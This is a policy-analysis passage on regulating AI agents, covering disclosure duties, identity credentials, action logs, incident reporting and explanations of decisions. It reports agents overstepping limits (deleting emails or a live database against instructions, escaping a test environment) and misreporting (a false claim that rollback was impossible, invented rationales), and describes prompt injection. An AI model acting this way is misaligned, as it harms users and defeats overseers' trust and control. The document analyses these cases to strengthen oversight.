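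According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an agent that makes bookings, handles correspondence or negotiates contracts should disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. Developers often cannot predict whether an agent will encounter a person. In that case, they should build it to identify itself wherever such an encounter is reasonably likely. The agent should also identify itself to its own user at every new interaction and at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports back.

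If the agent in the hotel example fills in a booking form that only the hotel's computers process, it probably doesn't have to disclose that it is an AI, because it isn't dealing with a human. If it emails the front desk to ask for a late check-in, it should say that it is an AI agent acting for the traveller. If it passes the job to a second agent, which phones reception, the duty still applies to the call, because the guidelines cover multi-agent systems that end in contact with a person. They exclude messages between the two agents that no human is meant to see.

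This leaves out much of what a booking agent does. The more expensive hotel site might sell hundreds of rooms to agents, and Article 50(1) would not entitle it to know that they were agents. The guidelines also refer to a single person on whose behalf an agent acts, but the agent in the example works for the traveller and also earns the travel company $20. Naming only the traveller would be accurate but would still conceal the conflict of interest.

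The European Commission does not accept a sentence in the terms and conditions as sufficient notice, nor a vague label such as "assistant" or a general statement that "services on this website use AI". A machine-readable mark that people cannot perceive is also insufficient by itself, although that format would be the easiest for another company's software to use.

Developers need not give notice where it is obvious that someone is dealing with AI. The test is whether a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect member of the audience, which includes everyone likely to encounter the system, would have almost no doubt. A code-review tool sold only to professional programmers meets this test, but a helpdesk chatbot on a public website does not, because people who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one. The exception is also unavailable where the audience includes children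 or other vulnerable people for whom the interaction is less obvious, so the developer of a booking agent open to the public could hardly ever rely on it.

### How firm the duty is

The part about naming the principal has a weaker legal basis than the rest. Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system, and the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, describes the duty the same way. The guidelines are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A developer whose agent disclosed that it was an AI but hid its principal would have a credible defence.

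The statutory duty took effect before the guidelines were formally adopted, with no grace period for agents already on the market. In *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the Commission approved the text on July 20 but postponed formal adoption until all the translations were ready, and made the guidelines applicable only from then.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, which caps the fine at €120,000 for a start-up with a turnover of €4 million. National authorities handle most enforcement, and anyone can complain to them. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose developer also built the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT Agent.

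Developers have little official help with compliance beyond the guidelines. The Commission has endorsed a voluntary Code of Practice, which gives companies that follow it a recognised way to show that they mark and label AI-generated content properly, but the Code does not cover Article 50(1). Each developer has to decide how its agents identify themselves, so a hotel receptionist may hear different wording from different developers' agents.

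### Replacing the password with a credential

A spoken or written notice is only a claim, and the counterparty may want to check it. If the traveller gives the agent a password for the hotel site, the agent's login looks like the traveller's own. The site's operator cannot tell which company configured the software or whether the traveller set a spending limit. The traveller has to change the password to be sure of stopping the agent.

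Other methods give the site more information:

| How the agent connects | What the site can establish | How someone can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| User's password | Someone has the password | The user changes the password |
| Password and a self-description | The software claims to be a particular agent | The site blocks that description |
| Cryptographically signed requests | Which company's agent sent them | The site blocks that company's key |
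| Delegated credential | The user, the deployer and the scope of authority | The user or the issuer cancels that credential |

A delegated credential could build on OAuth 2.0, a standard that already lets apps reach part of someone's account without the password. For the hotel booking, the process might run as follows:

1. The traveller logs in to the hotel site directly and authorises the agent to book one room for March 3 to 5, for no more than $450.
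2. The site issues a token, a digitally signed statement that names the traveller, the travel company running the agent, the limits and an expiry time.
3. The agent presents the token when it books and uses a secret key to prove that it is the agent named there.
4. The site checks the signature, the key and the expiry time, and makes sure nobody has revoked the token. It then compares the booking with the limits and would reject a $900 suite.
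5. If the traveller has second thoughts, or the site detects abuse, either can cancel the token. The traveller's password keeps working.

Here the hotel site issues the token itself. An agent that visits dozens of unfamiliar sites would need an outside issuer to vouch for the traveller and the company. The Commission suggests using the EU's Digital Identity Wallets for this, which can hold verified statements about an agent's identity and authority. *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), from the digital identity software company SpruceID, proposes a credential that lists the agent's owner and permitted capabilities and traces its authority back to a legally responsible person.

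In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the technical side of agent identification. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a demonstration project that would adapt existing standards, including OAuth, and link each agent to a specific user. They left basic questions open, asking how an agent should prove its authority for a particular action and how to give it the fewest permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do.

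The project would begin with agents inside companies, where the same organisation can control both the agent and the systems it uses. Booth and colleagues left "external agents from untrusted sources", such as a stranger's agent visiting a hotel site, for possible later work. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible, was still inviting comments in November 2026 on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. A legislature that mandated verifiable credentials for consumer agents today would be acting before the standards exist.

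### Impostors, hijacked agents and privacy

The self-description in the table is usually a user-agent string, the text a browser sends to describe itself to a website. Software can put anything there. A program that copies prices in bulk might pose as a popular shopping agent to get in, and a shopping agent might pose as an ordinary browser. Signed requests stop the first fraud because the impostor lacks the agent's secret key, but they don't stop an agent that sends no signature and behaves like a person.

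To try to catch agents that don't identify themselves, a site could demand proof of humanity from every visitor without a credential. That would inconvenience people who do their own shopping and might require them to reveal who they are. Requiring developers to make their agents identify themselves looks preferable, because a regulator can test a product directly and fine the company if the product conceals that it is software.

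A valid credential also does not prove that the agent is doing what its user wants. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or message, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. The hijacked agent still passes every identity check. Narrow limits on the credential would reduce the damage, since an agent authorized to spend only $450 on a hotel room cannot empty a bank account.

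Identity disclosure also has a drawback for honest users. A person can usually compare hotel prices without giving a name. If an agent had to name its principal at every site it visited, each hotel would get a record of who was looking for a room and when, and could use it to set the price. Credentials can be designed to reveal less. During the search, an agent could prove that a verified customer had authorised it without naming the customer. It would have to give the name only when it booked, because that is when someone might need to hold the customer responsible.

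### Amazon tries to block Perplexity

A site that can recognise agents can block them. Before Perplexity launched its Comet browser, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products were not allowed in its store. Judge Smith (2026) wrote in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that the core of the dispute was Perplexity's decision not to send a user-agent string revealing that a customer had switched on the agent. That string would have allowed Amazon to block the agent.

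Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and California's equivalent. It argued that the agent might not choose the best price or delivery method and created security risks. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Each side had a commercial motive. Advertising is less effective when an agent goes straight to a product, and Amazon had launched its own AI agents in 2025.

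In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had obtained. The order never took lasting effect, because the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended it during the appeal and overturned it on August 4. The decision turned on how Comet works:

- The browser on the customer's computer requests pages from Amazon.
- The agent sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers.
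- Perplexity's servers return instructions on where to go next, but never contact Amazon's servers themselves.

The anti-hacking law applies to a person who "accesses" a computer without authorisation. Smith held that the customer was the one accessing Amazon, using the agent as a tool. Because the law is mainly criminal, the court resolved doubts against liability. It also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers guilty of aiding a crime, and it found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place in September.

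The court ruled only on a preliminary injunction, and it expressly left open other claims and cases where a company exercises more control over its agent. It did not decide whether agents should identify themselves. Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, but the customer, rather than Perplexity, would be in breach of them.

A law that required Comet to identify itself to websites would have given Amazon the means to block it. Blocking may be reasonable when an agent is insecure or overloads a site, and a site can fairly object to serving visitors it cannot identify. But a dominant retailer could also use the disclosure to block any agent that finds cheaper goods elsewhere. Lawmakers who want agents to identify themselves to other machines should therefore consider adding a conduct rule that forbids large platforms to block an agent merely because it belongs to a competitor.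 The rule would be hard to enforce, because a platform could cite security or slow down its pages for agents, but without it disclosure could leave shoppers with less choice.

### What people do when they learn it is AI

The best-known experiment on AI notices is from 2019, when chatbots were much less capable. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive sales calls from either human staff or a chatbot. A chatbot that did not identify itself sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed at the start of the call that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by almost 80%.

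Customers were curter with the chatbot when they were told it was one, and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, even though the software was the same. The effect was smaller among people with experience of AI and when the disclosure came later in the call. Article 50 does not allow a late disclosure, because people must be told by the time of the first interaction.

The effect would probably be a different size today, since people are much more used to talking to AI. But it explains why companies might prefer silence, and why the unravelling described by Grossman and Milgrom could fail here, since even a company with an excellent agent may lose sales by disclosing that it is an AI. The experiment also did not measure whether the purchases were good for customers, so we can't tell from it whether the 80% fall hurt them or spared them a bad deal.

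More recent experiments on persuasion found that labels had almost no effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points. About 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far they changed their minds or how accurate they thought the message was.

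Those participants read a single message, whereas agents hold conversations. But Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for conversations in *Dialogues with Large Language Models Reduce Conspiracy Beliefs Even When the AI Is Perceived as Human*. A chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about as much when people thought it was an AI as when they thought it was a human expert.

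In the sales calls, the notice gave people a reason to end the conversation early. In the persuasion experiments, participants had agreed to take part and saw the arguments regardless of the label. A notice may therefore have more effect on whether people deal with an agent than on what they believe after listening to it. This explanation is tentative because the studies also differ in date, country and subject.

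Disclosure can also reduce trust. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people who admitted using AI for their work were trusted less than those who kept quiet. Those who were caught were trusted even less than those who admitted it, so the incentive to disclose depends on the chance of exposure. These experiments were about people who used AI as an aid, so customers may react differently to a company whose agent deals with them directly.

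The Commission wants notices to help people adjust their trust to the situation. Lower trust is an improvement only if people had trusted the agent too much, and "this is an AI" does little to help them judge whether they had. A traveller who hears it learns nothing about the $20 commission, and might be just as suspicious of an agent that takes no commissions.

### Companion chatbots: notices and crisis protocols

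American states have gone further with companion chatbots, which hold continuing and often personal conversations. Many of these chatbots are not agents in the sense used here, but the laws require an AI notice and impose a duty to act. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve laws passed so far. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

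All twelve laws require a clear notice that the user is communicating with AI. Some require it only at the start, while others also require reminders. New York's law requires one at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. Washington's law also requires companies to prevent a chatbot from expressly claiming to any user that it is human.

All twelve also require companies to have a crisis protocol for detecting when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, and for referring that person to a crisis service or other help. Most of these states prohibit companies from offering the chatbot without one. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require further steps when the signs are repeated or severe, and Oregon's law calls for companies to base those steps on clinical best practice.

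The notice and the crisis protocol address different problems. A notice helps someone who has mistaken a chatbot for a person. Someone who chose a companion chatbot because it is always available usually knows what it is, but can still become dependent on it or tell it about a plan to end their life. A crisis protocol can help that user whether or not they know it is a chatbot. It can still fail, for instance if the software misses an indirect remark or the user ignores a hotline number, since the referral is also information that the user has to act on.

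Tobey and colleagues found that all of these state laws except New York's and Rhode Island's add duties for minors, such as taking reasonable measures to block sexually explicit content and prevent emotional manipulation. Connecticut has the strictest rule, which bars companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Lawmakers evidently did not think that telling a child "I am an AI" would be enough. These laws are too new for anyone to know which of their requirements prevent harm.

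Reminders might even hurt some users. *Reminders That Chatbots Are Not Human Are Risky* (Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, 2026) argues that people who seek out companion chatbots generally know they are talking to software, and that many confide in it for that reason. Telling an isolated person that their main source of support is not human could leave them feeling more alone. The article draws on existing research and did not test mandated reminders, so it shows that the harm is plausible but not how often it occurs.

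The same concern applies in Europe. The European Commission considers one notice enough in most cases but expects periodic reminders in riskier ones, including conversations with companion chatbots and with people in emotional distress. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry most about these users. A trial could randomly vary the timing and wording of reminders and measure loneliness and hours of use. Until such evidence exists, it would be safer to let companies postpone a scheduled reminder while a crisis protocol is running, as long as the chatbot still answers truthfully when asked whether it is human.

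## What was done: action logs and incident reports

A booking agent can identify itself correctly at every site it visits and still pay $450 for a $425 room. Anyone trying to discover the overpayment needs the agent's action log. A regulator or the traveller's lawyer will usually read the log weeks later, knowing nothing about the booking, so it has to contain enough detail for them to reconstruct what happened.

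### What a log has to contain

Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, propose that companies record an agent's objectives, permissions and configuration before it starts. As it works, they would record its actions, its use of tools, its dealings with outside systems and every human approval or override. They illustrate the scheme with a hypothetical email agent and have not tested whether outsiders can reconstruct events from it. For the hotel booking, a log along these lines might look like this:

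| What to record | Entry for the hotel booking | What a reader could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Book this room for March 3 to 5 | Whether the agent did what the traveller asked |
| Permissions | One room, no more than $450 | Whether the agent exceeded its authority |
| Configuration | Model version, and a rule to prefer the partner site | Whether the company caused the choice |
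| Tool calls | Each search, page opened and form sent, with times | The order of events |
| Data used | Offers of $425 and $450, with their terms | Whether the agent had found a cheaper room |
| Approvals | The traveller agreed to $450 at checkout | Whether a person consented, and to what |
| Result | Confirmation number and a charge of $450 | Whether the booking went through |

A travel company would most like to leave out the configuration entry, which shows that the company told the agent to prefer the partner site. Without that entry, the log shows only that the agent found a cheaper room and passed it over, which could have been a mistake.

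The instruction given to the agent matters just as much. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes a February 2026 case involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent. A security researcher at Meta told the agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for approval, and reported that it deleted emails anyway. A list of tool calls would show only ordinary deletions. A reader who could also see the instruction, and that no approval followed it, would recognise that the agent had disobeyed.

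### Why the agent should not write its own log

Asking an agent what it did is quicker than reading a log, but the answer may be false. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin, who was trying out Replit's coding agent, reported that it had deleted a live database despite instructions to change nothing. The agent then told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked.

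An agent's report is text generated by the model, and nothing guarantees that it matches what the software did. The model may have misread an error message or lost track of an earlier step. The surrounding software can keep a more reliable record because it executes every action the model picks and can log each one. The company can also block the model from accessing the log. American trucks already use a similar system. According to the California Highway Patrol, an electronic logging device records driving time by synchronising with the engine, so it does not depend on the driver to write down the hours.

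The agent's account is still worth keeping to compare with the log. If the agent told the traveller that it had booked the cheapest room and the log contains a cheaper offer of $425, the reviewer has found a problem.

### Making tampering detectable

Keeping the log away from the model does not keep it away from the travel company, which controls the software and has a commission to hide. A common safeguard is to chain the entries together with a hash function, a formula that turns any text into a short code. Changing a single character of the text produces a completely different code. The software calculates each entry's code from the entry itself and the code before it:

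code of entry k = H(entry k, code of entry k − 1)

If the company edits entry 40 of 100, changing the $425 offer to $455, the code for entry 40 no longer matches, and neither do the later codes, because each depends on the one before it. The company could hide the edit by recalculating codes 40 to 100. A law could prevent this by requiring the company to send the latest code to an independent body every hour. The code would reveal nothing about the traveller, but the company could no longer rewrite anything more than an hour old without being caught.

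A chain of codes exposes later changes to a log, but not entries that were false from the start or actions that the software never recorded. To detect these, an investigator needs a second record, such as the hotel site's record of the booking and the commission. The two records are easier to match if the agent presents a verifiable credential that both sides can log.

### What the EU will require, and when

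The EU AI Act will require action logs, but only for high-risk systems and not before December 2027. These are systems used in sensitive areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and systems that form part of products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act has no separate category for agents, so the rules for an agent depend on what it does. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but a customer-service agent that processes refunds generally is not, unless it feeds into decisions about credit or insurance. Annex III does not list hotel booking either.

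Three articles divide the work of keeping logs:

- *Article 12* tells developers to build the system so that it automatically records events throughout its lifetime.
- *Article 19* makes developers keep the logs that are under their control.
- *Article 26* makes deployers keep the logs that are under theirs.

The minimum period is six months for both, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. The compliance site Blue Note Logic reproduces the wording for deployers. If an applicant learns a year later that a recruitment agent had been marking people down, the records may already have been deleted.

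Article 12 of the EU AI Act is much less specific than the hotel table. The recorded events must be relevant to identifying risks and "substantial modification" of the system, and to monitoring it after sale and during use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must cover the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified it. For every other system, the detail only has to be appropriate to the intended purpose, so a developer could dispute whether it must record an agent's configuration.

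Article 12 also does not mention tampering. The Act's cybersecurity requirement, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system, but not a company editing its own records.

Responsibility for keeping logs depends on who controls them, which works poorly for agents. If a recruitment agent runs on the developer's servers and the employer sees only its recommendations, the developer and the employer each have only part of the record. Developers must, where relevant, explain to deployers how to collect, store and interpret the logs, and datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* notes that developers must also give the authorities access. None of the three articles entitles a rejected applicant to a copy.

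These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The EU postponed them through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 for the systems in Annex III and from August 2, 2028 for those in Annex I. The amendments did not change the text of Article 12.

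One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Companies that follow an official "harmonised" standard are presumed to comply with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated by its research service in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the others, including one on logging. Until the logging standard exists, developers have to judge for themselves how much detail their logs need.

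Agents that change with use pose a particular difficulty. A recruitment agent that remembers past cases might gradually start ranking people differently from the version its developer assessed. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act if nobody can trace such drift. A log would have to record the contents of the agent's memory as well as its actions.

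### The chance of catching a violation

Agents can produce far more entries than people can read, so a regulator will usually check a sample. If the regulator picks a fraction f of entries at random and the log contains n violations, the chance of catching at least one is:

P(at least one caught) = 1 − (1 − f)^n

The formula subtracts the chance of missing every violation from 1. With 1% sampling, each violation has a 99% chance of being missed. The chance of missing all of 200 violations is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the chance of catching at least one is about 87%.

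| Violations in the log | Chance of catching one or more, checking 1% | Chance of catching one or more, checking 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 50 | 39% | 99% |
| 200 | 87% | Almost 100% |

Sampling action logs is suited to detecting repeated steering, such as a rule that sends every traveller to a partner site. It is nearly useless against a single act like deleting a database, because a regulator would have to read 95% of the log to have a 95% chance of finding it, and the data would be gone by then. Requiring approval before the deletion would do more good.

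The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every violation they see. If they recognise only half, the effective sampling rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the chance of catching at least one of 200 violations falls from 87% to 63%. A 1% sample of a log with 200 violations also contains only two on average, and the company could dismiss those as glitches. The regulator should treat a confirmed violation as a reason to search the whole log for others like it.

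A regulator can improve the odds by, for example, reading every entry that records a deletion or a payment above $1,000 and sampling the rest. This works as long as dangerous actions are easy to pick out. Steering is harder to target this way, because an overpriced booking looks like any other until someone compares the offers.

### Letting software read the log

Software can check every log entry against rules that it can apply mechanically. A program could go through 10,000 bookings and flag each one where the agent paid more than the lowest price it had found. Cheng, Cheng and Siu suggest using fixed rules for clear prohibitions and a language model for ambiguous cases, such as whether two rooms with different cancellation terms count as "the same".

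False alarms then become the main problem. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 bookings break the rule, and the software catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the 9,800 that comply. It would produce 180 correct flags and 196 false ones, so a person would have to review 376 bookings, fewer than half of them violations. That is far less work than reading all 10,000, but the advantage would shrink if the false-alarm rate rose.

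A language model that reviews logs may share the weaknesses of the agent it checks. A prompt injection aimed at the booking agent could end up in the log and mislead the reviewing model too. Human reviewers should therefore check a sample of the entries the model passed, since otherwise nobody would know how many violations it misses.

### Electronic logs in American trucks

The United States has already tested replacing logs that workers wrote themselves with tamper-resistant ones. The federal hours-of-service rule, a conduct rule meant to reduce fatigue, limits truck drivers to 14 hours of work a day. Drivers could easily falsify their paper logbooks. From December 18, 2017, the Department of Transportation required electronic logging devices in nearly all heavy trucks. It had predicted that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

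*Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) tested this with a difference-in-differences design. Many of the largest carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate barely affected them and they served as the comparison group. The study used data from four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018.

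Compliance with the hours rule improved. Violations fell by 43% at single-truck carriers, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*. Some of that drop may reflect tidier records rather than shorter hours. *ELD Mandate* (Lockridge, 2022) reports that most citations under the old system were for "form and manner" errors in the logbook, which electronic logging devices virtually eliminated.

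But violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, rose 26% at the same single-truck carriers. Scott and colleagues call this "offense displacement", meaning that people shift from violations the monitor records to ones it doesn't. Drivers earn more by covering more miles, so once they could no longer hide extra hours in paper logs, some apparently drove faster to fit the same trip into the permitted hours.

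Crashes at small carriers did not fall relative to crashes at large ones. Lockridge gives increases of 11.6% for independent owner-operators and 9% for carriers with two to 20 trucks, but in their own summary the researchers say only that crashes "may have increased". The cautious wording is safer because small and large carriers differ in many ways that could affect crash rates. The data also end less than nine months after the mandate began and only five months after strict enforcement began, so drivers may have adapted since.

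A separate difference-in-differences study by Elking (2022) found that the mandate did not reduce road deaths. The government had forecast 26 fewer deaths, a drop that would be hard to detect among the thousands of people who die in truck crashes each year. The potential benefit was limited because fatigue plays a part in only some crashes. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020) estimates that fatigued drivers are involved in at most about 20% of bus and large truck crashes.

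The devices, then, made drivers follow the hours rule more closely, but there is no good evidence that they made roads safer.

A travel company could respond to logging much as the drivers did. If regulators check whether the agent paid more than the lowest price it found, the company can stop the agent from visiting the cheaper site. The log would then contain a single offer of $450 and no violation. To catch this, a regulator would have to examine which sites the agent searched or make its own test bookings.

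### Cost and privacy

Small truck operators and large carriers still disagree about whether devices that log drivers' work hours are worth having. FreightWaves' *Trucking groups clash over logging driver work hours* reports that an association of owner-operators told the Department of Transportation that the costs outweigh the benefits, while the trade group for large carriers defended the devices because they improve compliance. Both positions fit the evidence, but each also suits the side that holds it, since many large carriers had bought the devices before they were required. Logging rules for agents could divide companies similarly, because small deployers would have fewer customers to spread the cost over.

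Logs also contain information about people who have done nothing wrong. A full record of the hotel booking would include where the traveller will stay from March 3 to 5, and perhaps a passport number. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that an agent with access to several parts of someone's life can infer things the person never disclosed, such as illness or financial distress. Anyone who reads the agent's logs could make the same inferences.

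In trucking, the mandate led to more surveillance than was needed to enforce the hours rule. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* describes how employers added their own monitoring to the required device. Regulators had acknowledged that many firms would comply by buying systems with more features than required.

A logging law for agents could limit this by restricting use of the logs to safety, disputes and enforcement. It could also require entries to leave out sensitive details, for example by recording that the agent entered a passport number on a hotel's form but not the number itself. Deciding how long to keep the logs is harder, because keeping them longer helps people who discover a problem late but also increases the amount of data that could be stolen.

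### Reporting incidents

Regulators would spend less time searching logs for trouble if companies reported incidents to them. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system will have to inform the developer immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. In the United States, Genasci Smith and colleagues, writing for Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, want Congress to require developers and deployers of consumer agents to report incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) if they involve unauthorised actions, financial damage, or major and harmful departures from a user's instructions. Companies would have to report more severe incidents sooner.

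Other reporting proposals in Congress focus on the most capable models and catastrophic threats. Two events in summer 2026 show why these worry legislators. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the internal systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents had taken unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 test cases.

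The Stanford proposal covers smaller harms, and one of its examples is an agent that books a costly partner hotel. One weakness is that the travel company in the $450 case would have to report its own business model as an incident, because the agent did what the company configured it to do. The proposal also does not specify how much financial damage makes an incident reportable. If a $25 overpayment counted, the FTC could receive more reports than it could read, but a threshold of $1,000 per customer would exclude steering. One solution would be to add up the losses from a single cause, so that 10,000 bookings overpaid by $25 each would count as a $250,000 loss.

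Reports that depend on a company's own effort can also be skewed. Lockridge describes research by Scott and Balthrop on a federal programme that lets trucking firms ask regulators to disregard crashes the firms could not have prevented. Firms with more than 5,000 trucks disputed 9.2% of their crashes, while those with one truck disputed 0.1%. As a result, large firms looked 25% safer relative to independent drivers, but the adjusted figures predicted future crashes no better than the unadjusted ones.

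With agents, the distortion could be in the opposite direction. A developer that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that barely looks, and will seem more dangerous if the FTC publishes only the totals. Dividing incidents by the number of tasks would correct for a company's size, but not for how closely it monitors its agents. Regulators could check for under-reporting by sampling the logs of companies that report very few incidents.

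Law360's *Wash. AG Proposes Notice Rule On AI Personal Data Access* reports that the Washington State attorney general's office recommended a law requiring organisations that use AI to tell residents if an agent accesses their personal information without authorisation. Residents already receive many data breach notices. In the year covered by the office's *AG's annual Data Breach Report recommends stronger protections for Washingtonians' personal information*, organisations reported 197 breaches and sent more than 3.5 million notices, in a state of about eight million people. Another notice may be easy to ignore unless it explains what the agent saw and what the resident can do about it, such as changing a password.

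Legislators would also have to define "without authorisation". An agent with a valid login might open 500 customer files when its task required only one. A log of the agent's instruction, its permissions and the files it opened would help to settle whether that was a breach. Without such a log, the organisation might not know which customers to notify.

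## On what basis: the reasons an agent gives

Suppose a bank has an AI agent read loan applications, and the agent recommends rejecting one. Its action log lists the documents it opened and the recommendation it made, but not which details in those documents led to the recommendation. The applicant needs that information to correct a mistake or submit a stronger application.

People use "explanation" for three different things here.

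- *Factors* are the facts that moved the decision. If the agent would have approved the same application from someone who had lived at their address for longer, length of residence was a factor.
- *Policy* means the criteria that the bank set, such as rejecting anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of their income.
- *The model's account* is the text that the agent's language model generates about its own reasoning, either while it works on the case or when someone asks it for a justification.

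The reason an agent gives for a choice may not match the factor that decided it or the policy behind it. In the hotel example, the deciding factor was the site's partnership with the travel company, and the policy was to prefer partner sites. The model could still write that it chose the site for its good reviews.

### What the laws require

Under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down a complete application has 30 days to send an adverse-action notice. The notice must either give specific reasons or tell applicants that they have 60 days to ask for them, according to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*

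The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, interprets this duty in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored, and must include every principal one. The lender must name a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if its connection to creditworthiness is unclear. But the lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough as a stated reason.

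The commentary accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons. A lender with a points system may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who barely passed, or furthest below all applicants. In this invented case, the two methods give different answers:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
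| Payment history | 40 | 45 | 65 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Income | 30 | 40 | 42 |

The applicant's largest gaps are in length of residence (15 points) and income (10) when compared with people who barely passed, but in payment history (25) and length of residence (15) when compared with all applicants. A lender that gives two reasons could therefore cite either income or payment history alongside length of residence, and either notice would be accurate.

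These rules cover scoring systems and people who review files. They are harder to apply to a language model that reads a whole application, because it assigns no points to compare. The CFPB issued a circular on notices for decisions based on complex algorithms but withdrew it in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The regulation remains, so lenders still have to give accurate reasons but have less official guidance on how to find them.

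EU law requires more disclosure about the policy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

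Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on most of the high-risk systems in Annex III. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The EU has postponed the main rules for those systems to December 2027, so this right may have little practical effect before then.

Colorado's act requires companies to explain the technology's part in an adverse decision, and the state's draft rules added a requirement to give the principal reasons. Under the draft, a generic reference to "internal policies" would not have been enough, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. The state has since adopted its rules. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that they cover decisions about existing loans as well as new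 ones, and specify when a company can decline a request for human review.

None of these laws requires the model's own account of its reasons. A company might still paste that account into its notices, because it costs almost nothing to generate and reads like an explanation. In the United States, the notice would be lawful only if the account happened to describe the actual factors behind the decision.

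### What an applicant can do with an explanation

An applicant needs to see the data to correct an error in it. If a bank gives "length of residence" as its reason for denying a loan, someone who has lived at the same address for nine years cannot tell whether the bank's file lists nine months. Under Colorado's act, banks will have to show customers the data that AI used to deny a loan, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

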